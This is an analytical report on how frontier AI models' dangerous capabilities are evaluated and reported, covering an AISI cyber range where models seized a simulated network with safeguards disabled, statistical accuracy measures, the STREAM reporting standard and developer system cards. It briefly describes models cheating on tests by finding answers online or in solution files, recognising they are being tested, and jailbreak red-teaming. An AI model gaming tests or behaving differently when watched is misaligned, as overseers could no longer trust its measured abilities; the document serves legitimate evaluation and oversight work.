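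AISI was far more explicit about its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the network's research section without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

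AISI disclosed that it had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test. The results therefore measure the models' ability, and don't show that anyone with a ChatGPT account could now break into a well-protected company. They are most relevant to someone who steals a model, finds a way round its safeguards, or has approved access to a version with fewer restrictions.

The network also had no person or AI responding to signs of an attack, only automated protection, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, which would have given a security team a long time to notice the attack. AISI's test did not measure how often a team would have noticed.

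A configuration error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended, which let them skip a stage of the planned task. Measuring how much this helped would require a new test with the error corrected. The error casts less doubt on the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same access, the error alone cannot explain why it failed and the two newer models succeeded.

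Other conditions made the simulation unlike a typical company's network. AISI turned off one built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Most organisations rely on the cloud, so it is hard to say whether their networks would be easier or harder to attack.

AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The newer models had no failures, so this mainly matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have avoided its failures with more help.

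The budget clearly mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. UK AISI allows five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each for a set of shorter cyber tasks. That limit is reasonable for a short task, but on Zero Energy it would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded. A report that included these failures without stating the limit would have made the model look far less dangerous than it is.

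### Errors in the grading

Errors in the answer key or careless grading change a score even when the model's answers stay the same. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. An error of that size hardly matters when models score around 40%, but near the top of a test it can be larger than the differences between models.

Faulty grading can also distort other measurements, such as how well an agent predicts its own success. The Princeton researchers found errors in the grading of τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. An agent that solved a task and was confident of its answer looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports that almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success when the researchers kept only tasks whose grading they had verified.

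Starace used GAIA's official scoring program instead of an AI grader. Such a program can still mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so the prompts for the two structured scaffolds included an instruction to return only the bare value. Some of the apparent improvement in problem-solving may therefore come from following the format more closely.

### Two kinds of accuracy

A model's score will vary even when every test condition is the same. The Princeton researchers found that an agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at the same task in another, under identical conditions. They therefore ran each task five times, but repeating a test reduces only part of the uncertainty.

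*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test could have included.

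Suppose a model has a chance *p*ᵢ of answering question *i* correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is the average of *p*ᵢ over the *n* questions in the test, and its generalised accuracy is the average over the whole population of similar questions. Testers ask each question *K* times. Let *W* be the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single question, and let *B* be the variance of *p*ᵢ from one question to another. The squared standard error of the score is then:

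- *W*/(*nK*) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*) as an estimate of generalised accuracy.

Repeating the same questions reduces *W*/(*nK*), but only adding more questions can reduce *B*/*n*. For example, two models might each average 80% on a test of 100 questions. The first always gets the same 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, but its generalised accuracy has a standard error of 4 points however often the testers repeat the test. The second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Its standard error for both kinds of accuracy is 4 points after one run and about 1.3 after ten.

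A confidence interval is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which accuracy it describes. OpenAI's intervals for o3, which captured variation over repeated attempts at the same problems, are closer to intervals for benchmark accuracy. A reader judging whether a model could help with a kind of task, and not just with the test's examples, needs the wider interval for generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

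Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models. These statistical models estimate each language model's underlying ability and each question's difficulty together, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. They produced accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across that larger population. They also require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

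The analysis also found differences that an average score doesn't show. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of which questions would be hard for the models. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a task about spotting invalid logic. Across repeated runs, the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success rate varied more between table questions. Adding questions would therefore do most to make the table score more precise, while repeated runs would help more with the logic score.

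Zero Energy has the same limitation in an extreme form because it is a single item. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for its success rate that extends down to about 76%. That interval applies only to further attempts on the same simulated network under the same conditions. Repeating the test on this one network, however many times, would not let AISI measure how much success varies between networks.

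### Identical conditions or the best effort for each model?

Evaluators want to compare models fairly, which seems to require identical conditions. They also want to learn the most each model can do, which requires conditions suited to that model. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing lists comparability and performance optimisation as separate design principles, as the Princeton comment notes, and a single test often can't satisfy both.

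Testing models under identical conditions removes an obvious source of bias. If a developer spends a month tuning the scaffold for its own model and runs a competitor's with default settings, the result reflects the tuning as well as the models, even if the developer didn't mean to mislead anyone. Starace reports that METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the rest.

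But testing every model under the same conditions can still favor some of them. With ReAct, the three leading models on GAIA's harder questions were about 20 points apart. When each model used whichever of the three scaffolds worked best for it, excluding spoiled runs, they were within 4 points of one another. An evaluator who tested every model with ReAct alone would have concluded that Opus was far behind.

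The same problem affects estimates of how far openly downloadable models trail the leading closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI put the lag at about seven months on The Last Ones. AISI also said its tests might slightly underestimate what the open models could do, because it had not tuned the tests for them. The true lag could therefore be somewhat shorter, which matters because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

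A weakness of best-effort testing is that it has no clear stopping point. Trying more setups can only raise the best score, and part of the rise will be luck if testers choose the setup using the same questions as the reported score. They can avoid this by choosing it on separate practice questions. If they also state how much time and money they spent on each model, readers can judge whether one had an advantage.

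ARC-AGI-3 shows why it helps to have results from both the standard setup and OpenAI's adapter. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score with the adapter rose from 99.9% to 100%. It had almost no room to rise, so it is little help in judging whether the newer model is better. The score on the standard setup rose by 7.6 points, which suggests progress. Without the adapter result, however, the standard score would wrongly suggest that the model still cannot solve much of the test.

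A rule-out claim should rest on the best-effort score, because a person trying to cause harm would not stay with the evaluator's standard setup. If the best-effort score is 30 points above the standard score, someone could get much more ability out of the model by writing better software around it, without changing the model itself, even long after its release. A developer that publishes only the standard score leaves that possibility out of the risk judgement.

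Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, which can show whether a headline result depends heavily on the setup. The extra runs are often inexpensive for a company that trains models like GPT-6 Astra. At the median cost per run, another 12 runs of Zero Energy would cost roughly $2,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $5,000 with GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is more expensive. ARC Prize put the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup at $26,000.

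## What should a report of an evaluation contain?

The most specific proposal for what an evaluation report should contain is STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), which McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025. It lists 28 details that a model report should include about tests of chemical and biological ability. Government bodies have since issued guidance on AI testing more broadly.

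### How STREAM works

The eight authors include staff of SecureBio, which co-created the VCT, and of METR, which tests models, along with researchers from the policy institute GovAI and Stanford University. They started with a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written in 2024 for analysing reports of weapons-related tests. Three of the authors extended it separately and merged their drafts. They then revised the merged draft with comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

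Other fields have used such lists for years. Medical researchers follow a checklist called CONSORT when they report a clinical trial, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019.

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. For test size, a report must at least give the number of questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the full test's length and an explanation of how the developer chose the questions. For each criterion, a report earns one point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the further requirement, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and no points if it misses the minimum.

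Extra detail in a report cannot make up for missing the minimum required information. For example, a confidence interval must include its confidence level, so "63% ± 13%" alone would get no credit for reporting uncertainty.

No single test is likely to need all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Six cover the grading of open-ended answers, three for human graders and three for automatic ones, and none of these apply to a multiple-choice test. Three others apply only if the developer compared the model with people, and two only if it did not. So 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, and 23 apply to an open-ended test with human graders and a human baseline.

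McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion on their list. They give half points to recognise developers' honest but incomplete efforts. Because every criterion carries the same weight, the list of unmet criteria is more useful than the total. A report that omits the number of questions loses as many points as one that omits a forecast of the next model's ability, although the first omission makes the model's score much harder to interpret.

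The developer must put the information in the model report itself. A human baseline from a benchmark's original paper counts only if the developer repeats it in the report. Under this rule, Anthropic would lose points for referring readers to earlier system cards, even though a determined reader could find the details there.

Two people grading the same report can disagree about whether a description has enough detail. STREAM tries to limit this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Its wording was revised after five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports. STREAM doesn't report how closely the five agreed, although it requires developers to publish that kind of figure for their own human graders.

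### What each group of criteria tells a reader

The criteria fall into six groups, which follow a test from the threat behind it to the decision the developer made.

To meet the three criteria on threat relevance, the developer must describe the attacker, the type of weapon and the abilities that AI would supply. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, the attacker is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The developer must also state what score, if any, would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose that score before the test.

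This group also requires a sample question and answer. Publishing one could be dangerous, so developers may black out parts of it. The sample entry on modifying a pathogen hides the pathogen, the gene and the method. Readers can still see that the question calls for a step-by-step laboratory protocol and that the hidden steps run to about 600 words. A similar entry would have shown readers whether Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons tested recall or planning.

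A developer can get full credit on that criterion without saying what score would be alarming if it declares that the test matters little to its safety assessment. But the developer then can't rely on the test if the result is reassuring.

The nine criteria on test construction, grading and scoring help a reader judge whether good answers lost marks or bad ones gained them. The developer must describe the format of the answers, who wrote the answer key and how it was checked. If people graded the answers, the developer must describe their qualifications and instructions, and state whether they knew which answers came from a model. If the grader was automatic, the developer must name the underlying model and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

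For human graders, the minimum is a statement of whether agreement was high, and full credit usually requires a statistic. The difference matters because raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of answers correct and agree on 90% of them. If each had handed out marks at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics the authors suggest, corrects for this:

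κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. These two graders get (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than their 90% observed agreement suggests.

Some of the statistics STREAM permits can hide a serious fault in an automatic grader. Its sample entry reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with human experts, which measures how closely the grader and the experts agree on the order of the answers. If the grader gave every answer one mark too many, the correlation would not change, but the model's score would be too high. A developer could earn full credit by reporting this correlation, so readers should also look for the average difference between the grader's marks and the experts'.

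The three elicitation criteria help readers judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and whether the result applies to the released model. The developer must say which version it tested. If it tested only an earlier version, full credit requires an estimate of how much the released version differs in ability. The report must also state which safeguards were on and whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, it must describe the prompts, tools and scaffold in detail and state the limits on time and tokens.

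That level of detail is a lot to ask, but readers learn almost nothing from a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning". McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique, such as giving a model tools, could raise its benchmark scores to rival those of much larger models.

The three criteria on model performance cover how well the model did, how precise the figure is and how much it depends on the test conditions. The developer must publish a suitable summary, usually the average and the highest score, with a measure of uncertainty. It must also give results under other conditions, or say that it did not test any. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected that a larger computing budget would have raised the model's score on the RNA task, but they lacked results under other conditions.

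Even the sample entry shows how easily such results can confuse readers. Its imaginary model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It reaches 63.7% when the testers also raise the resource limits and count only the best of five attempts. Because the testers made those last two changes together, readers can't tell how much of the final 11-point gain came from each change.

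STREAM also leaves the choice of uncertainty measure to the developer, so an interval that covers only benchmark accuracy could earn full credit.

The five baseline criteria help a reader compare the model's score with human performance and judge whether the comparison is fair. The developer must report how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and incentives they had. In the sample entry, 15 experts had eight hours and received $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. Experts who rush through a badly paid test will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

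The developer must also disclose any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was compared with virologists who had taken a harder version of the VCT.

If a developer has no human baseline, it must explain why and offer another reference point. It could ask a panel of experts what score would worry them. A developer whose model is well behind the leading models could show that a stronger model scores higher.

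Five criteria on interpretation require the report to state what the developer concluded, what would have changed that conclusion, and how much the model might improve over the next three to six months with better tools and prompting. For a model that anyone can download, the forecast must extend 12 to 24 months ahead.

The last two interpretation criteria are about the people who made the decision. The report must include how long they had to consider the results before release, which in some past cases was only hours or days, according to McCaslin and colleagues. It must also describe any notable disagreement. In the sample entry, three of eight team members object to the risk rating and an outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one, so readers can see that the rating was a close call.

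### A thin result, rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this result for an imaginary model:

"The model scored 46% on our internal test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the expert average of 56%. We conclude that it would give a novice little help in making a biological weapon."

The table sets out what a STREAM-style entry for the same test might contain.

| Group | Fuller entry |
|---|---|
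| Threat relevance | The test concerns a novice with an undergraduate science degree who wants to grow a known virus. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 40% without safeguards, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against the ability. A higher score would call for more tests. A typical question and answer appear below. |
| Test construction | The model answered 120 open-ended questions, which we drew at random from a set of 300. Four microbiologists wrote them and two others checked the answers. Another company's model graded the responses. An expert regraded 100 of them and agreed on 91 (kappa 0.82). |
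| Elicitation | We tested the released version and a version trained not to refuse. Each had one attempt per question, a limit of 16,000 tokens and no web access. We developed the prompt on 30 other questions. |
| Performance | The released version scored 46% (95% interval 37% to 55%) and refused 33 questions. The version trained not to refuse scored 63% (54% to 71%), or 68% with web search. |
| Baseline | Twelve experts with relevant doctorates averaged 56% (95% interval 49% to 63%). They had two hours and internet access but no AI. Each answered 30 questions from their own field, so they would probably do worse on the full test. |
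| Interpretation | We cannot rule out the ability and have applied stronger safeguards. The team had 12 days to study the results, and one of its six members wanted further tests before release. We expect better prompting to raise the score within six months. |

Both accounts are accurate about the 46%, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The released version answered 55 of the 120 questions correctly and refused 33. It was right on 63% of those it attempted, the same rate as the version trained not to refuse. The model's low score therefore came from its safeguards, and someone who got round them would have help that scored about as well as an expert on this test.

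A conclusion will often still hold when more detail is reported. If the version trained not to refuse had scored 30%, that detail would have made the developer's original claim more convincing.

The fuller entry takes about 250 words. Ten entries of that length would fill roughly five pages of a system card that has more than 200. McCaslin and colleagues also provide a three-page template, with one part for details common to all the tests and another for each test. They hope a clear list will save time for teams on tight commercial schedules, but they have not measured whether it does.

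Hiring 12 experts or regrading 100 answers takes far longer than describing that work in a report. STREAM was designed not to demand much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, so it often accepts an explanation instead. A developer can earn full credit without a human baseline, a check on its automatic grader or a test under other conditions, if it properly explains each omission.

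This makes STREAM practical to follow, but a report can score highly while describing a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. People who see only the score are most at risk of being misled, because they may take "28 out of 28" to mean that the testing was rigorous and never read the entry admitting that nobody checked the grader.

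A developer could also raise its average score by leaving a poorly documented test out of the report, because graders score only the tests that appear there. Some requirements, such as disclosing problems during the human baseline test, apply only where relevant. The paper acknowledges that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored these requirements.

### Fixing the conclusion in advance

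Preregistration means recording, before a test, how to analyse the results and which results would change the conclusion. This makes it harder to choose a danger threshold that suits the results. A developer that has just seen its model score 58% can more easily find reasons to set the threshold at 60%, which the model has not reached, than at 55%, which it has passed.

STREAM awards half a point for stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. The developer may revise the plan if something unexpected happens, as long as it discloses the change.

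In the sample entry, the developer has told the British and US government institutes that any three of five findings would put the model in a higher risk category. Three of the five are that the model beats the experts' average on at least two benchmarks, that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and that more than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stronger safeguards.

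A developer can preregister a decision that rests on expert opinion. This would have helped with Anthropic's CB-2 decision, where Mowshowitz could not tell what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic could have recorded in advance how many experts it would consult and how many would have to report novel ideas or sound strategic judgement.

A rule set before testing can still be a bad rule. Under the three-of-five rule, for example, a model that raised novices' performance by 80 points but met none of the other four conditions would stay in the lower category. Preregistering a threshold also does not show whether the developer ran tests that it never reported, unless the developer preregistered the full list of tests as well.

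The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with a model. Once the results come in, a missing number is easy to notice because the draft already has a place for it.

### What the official guidance adds

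The network's members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Its document is one of several that governments have written for people who test AI. The US draft, NIST AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 with an announcement titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ISED's post on what evaluators should share is part of a series by network members.

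All three are voluntary, as is STREAM. The table compares them.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | What to publish about chemical and biological benchmarks, from the threat to the decision | Full guidance on red-teaming and uplift studies; the quality of the tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Choosing, running, analysing and reporting automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Other types of evaluation, which NIST planned to cover later |
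| Best practice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Running existing automated tests, including elicitation, record-keeping and finding faults | Building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, uplift studies and the special problems of agents |
| Post by ISED | What to publish and what to withhold, for evaluations in general | Minimum levels, a scoring system and human baselines |

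NIST wrote its draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, though it also invited comments from people who use the results, such as procurement specialists. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. In July, the network's document still referred readers to the draft.

The two documents are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence of good practice than agreement between independent groups would be. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated testing. According to NIST (2026), the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. The network's document also cites the draft throughout.

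The network's advice is strongest on what testers should record. They should keep the full transcript of every run, including the automatic grader's, along with the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Most of this would not fit in a model report, but if a reader later questions a score, the testers can check the transcripts to see whether the model refused, misunderstood the question or gave a correct answer that the grader rejected.

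The network also suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, then using 70–80% of the questions to develop the prompts and settings and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. This avoids tuning the test on the questions that produce the final score. The network calls failure to separate development questions from final ones one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

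Setting aside some questions for tuning makes the final score on a small test less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the testers keep 25 for the final result, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 if they use all 100. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and testers with a short benchmark might do better to write extra questions for tuning. In both cases, the report should identify the questions used to calculate the score.

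The network goes beyond STREAM's criteria in two ways. It says testers should look for cheating, such as a model searching for the benchmark's answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. It also says they should report any sign in a model's output that it has recognised it is being tested, and discuss how this might affect the result. The absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because it may do so without writing anything about it.

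These additions matter for rule-out claims because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in use, and a report could meet all of STREAM's criteria without mentioning this possibility. STREAM does cover what a score implies about risk, which a tester could leave out while still following the network's document in full.

ISED covers the step from testing to publication more directly. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts is important when a developer pays for an outside test or controls access to the model. STREAM covers the developer's part in creating a benchmark, but has no general criterion for financial or other ties between the developer and the evaluator.

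Some of ISED's advice concerns the age and origin of the questions. The correct answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes over time, so a model can lose a mark because the answer key is old. Biology questions can also go out of date when researchers find a better method. A reader who knows when the test was written can allow for this.

Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, also record the circumstances of a test. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these include the computing resources and data available to the evaluators and whether anyone independently reviewed the work. An evaluator with two days and limited access may document a test well and still miss a dangerous ability. An Audit Card would show how little time and access the evaluator had.

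ISED expects templates for evaluation reports to become more common and links to one from CAISI, but it warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Developers focus on whatever a fixed list includes. If a template requires a confidence interval but not signs that the model recognised the test, a developer under time pressure will probably calculate the interval and not check the transcripts.

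A flexible format also means developers can leave out what embarrasses them. One workable compromise is to fix a short core, such as the model version, the number of questions, the safeguards, the grading and the uncertainty, and leave room for whatever else matters to a particular test. The core would keep reports comparable, and there are already plans to revise STREAM's list as the science develops.

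Small evaluators would also benefit from knowing which items to prioritise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that testers with limited resources may have to prioritise, but treats the order as an open question. STREAM weights its items equally, so it doesn't provide an order either.

### Reporting uplift studies

Benchmarks were the natural place to start because they are common and easy to describe. Uplift studies are harder to report because the result depends on the participants as well as the model. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a first draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, with an announcement titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so its advice may change.

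McCaslin and colleagues gathered preliminary advice by interviewing people who had run uplift studies. They suggest that these studies borrow from medicine, where researchers have long-standing rules for reporting trials, publishing their plans in advance and handling missing data. If eight of 30 novices drop out, for example, readers need to know which group they were in, because frustrated novices may have left the group without AI, which would make its average look better than it was.

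A report should describe the task carefully. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they may substitute a harmless one that is easier or harder to grow. They may also test people over a few days, although a real attacker would have months to learn. Some studies, including Anthropic's trial with Opus 4, ask only for a written plan, and many of the people interviewed were very doubtful that this resembles a real attack.

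The paper recommends that a developer explain how it chose the task and the measurements, whether it consulted experts, and which parts of a real attack the study left out. The developer should also justify its choice of participants. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to assume that some other group is similar enough. A study of biology students could give a very different answer from a study of people who have never worked in a laboratory.

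## What do frontier developers' safety reports leave out?

In October 2025, two months after STREAM came out, Reed and colleagues, who are three of its eight authors, used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on the Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Some reports from late 2026 describe test conditions more fully, but OpenAI and Anthropic still do not always say what result would have led them to judge a model more dangerous.

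### How the study graded three reports

The study compared one report from each of three companies with the standard. All three had voluntarily tested their models for chemical and biological risk and had described the tests in enough detail to compare. Some other developers had released no report on their leading model, or had written too little about these tests to make grading worthwhile.

For most tests, two authors worked through the criteria separately, noting the relevant passages and giving a short reason for each grade. All three authors then met to discuss the grades, settling most disagreements by consensus and voting on the rest. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Only one author did the first round for Gemini 2.5 Pro because time was short, but all three reviewed the grades.

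The table shows how many of the applicable STREAM criteria each report met fully or partly. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test.

| Report | Test | Criteria the report met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
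| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-documented tests | 5 of 19 each | 26% |

OpenAI described one of its tests considerably better than the other in the same document, so company disclosure policy can't fully explain the gaps.

For eight criteria, at least one test in the reports earned full credit. For another eight, the best grade was partial credit, and for the remaining seven, no test earned any credit. Under STREAM's scoring, a report that matched the best grade on every criterion would earn 12 of 23 points, or 52%.

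Developers could have improved their reports a good deal by adopting one another's practices. Some of the missing details were also easy to find. For example, the paper that introduced a benchmark often gives the number of questions and the experts' scores, so a developer only has to repeat them.

### What all three reports lacked

Of the seven criteria that no report met, Reed and colleagues single out three. These require a report to include a sample question and answer, a detailed account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's overall conclusion. The sample question criterion is 1(iii) in STREAM, but the study's text gives it three different numbers.

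Leaving out a sample question matters most when the test is private, because readers can look up questions from a public one. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is weaker when the report doesn't say how hard the testers tried to find it or whether any plausible result would have changed the conclusion.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the last criterion, since it published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine the results. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of the two long virology tasks and fell short on the other, and readers had no rule for interpreting this mixed result.

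OpenAI's safety framework provides for "indicative thresholds", which are test results, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Reed and colleagues recommended that OpenAI publish more of these.

Reed and colleagues could only guess why the companies had left these things out. The companies may not have thought of them, or may have had practical reasons. A developer might worry that a sample question would reveal something dangerous, or end up in a future model's training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question is much less likely to spoil the test than publishing the whole set, and that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen. OpenAI had already published questions redacted this way in a 2024 study of biological threats.

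Elicitation details might help attackers or have commercial value. The third criterion poses a more basic problem, because a company that weighs all its evidence together may not know in advance which combination would change its mind. Reed and colleagues suggest that the company publish an indicative list of worrying results and remain free to revise it. That seems a reasonable compromise, because even a list that is later abandoned shows readers what the company expected, and the company would have to explain the change.

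The study looked at only three reports on one area of risk, and it covered benchmarks but not uplift studies or red-teaming. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so they were likely to consider its criteria important. They invited the companies to comment, which could correct a misread passage but could not test whether the criteria were the right ones. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so a low count shows how far a report was from a later checklist and is not evidence that the company broke a promise.

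The choice of reports probably makes the industry look better than it was, because these reports were among the most detailed at the time and companies that published nothing were not graded. But the authors' impression was that reporting had been improving, so the counts from spring 2025 may make the reports of late 2026 seem worse than they are.

### What late-2026 reports disclose

OpenAI has changed the virology test that made o3 look no better than o1. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers an OpenAI model for life-science research, lists a "multi-select" virology test that is closer to the format SecureBio recommends. Readers can't compare the new virology scores with o3's 59% because the format has changed. The addendum also lists the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

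OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes some test conditions well. One set of tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. The card reports 95% confidence intervals for the share of attacks that the model refused. It also states that OpenAI switched off the classifiers and other safeguards used in production, so the results measure only the model's own resistance.

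Other AI models wrote these prompts, and for half of them OpenAI used an attacker model that had played no part in generating training data. A model trained against one attacker may learn to recognise patterns in that attacker's prompts without becoming harder to fool in general. For longer conversations, OpenAI showed how the success rate changed with the number of attempts allowed, and counted the model as successful only if it withheld harmful help every time. Readers can then look up the rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

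The two GPT-6.2 models followed in November. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). That left the question of whether they had also reached Critical in biology. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests used to assess High biological capability, tests used to assess Critical, and "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests OpenAI relied on for its rating.

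*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several biology tests. In one, called Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The description gives the number of results, their source and the answer format, which are all among STREAM's reporting criteria.

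Those details let readers work out how little the test could establish. Suppose each result tests one hypothesis and a model is right about 14 of the 21. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 83%, so the model might be no better than a coin toss. Results from the same laboratory may also resemble one another, which would make the sample less informative than 21 independent results. These limits are consistent with OpenAI's description of the test as exploratory.

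Using unpublished results prevents the model from finding the answers online or reproducing them from its training data. However, outsiders can't check the answer key. OpenAI could reduce this problem by releasing a few of the questions once the academics have published their work.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again had teams work with the model on a difficult scientific problem. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. In a scenario about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Only nine people had answered that question for Mythos 5.1, so the new results depend less on the opinions of a few individuals.

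Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. Assuming eight-hour days, this implies that the model made the work about seven and a half times as fast. Anthropic also reported problems with the software that participants used to access the model, and noted that these did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. This information about elicitation is useful because the same model might do better with more reliable software.

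### Outside testers fill some of the gaps

Outsiders can sometimes supply details about versions and timing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the tested configurations, which included a version with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, and versions with full production safeguards.

Refusal rates depended on which version was tested. In a test about evading screening, an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with production safeguards also refused every request. If a report gave only a refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra", readers couldn't tell which version it described, even though the rates ranged from very low to 100%.

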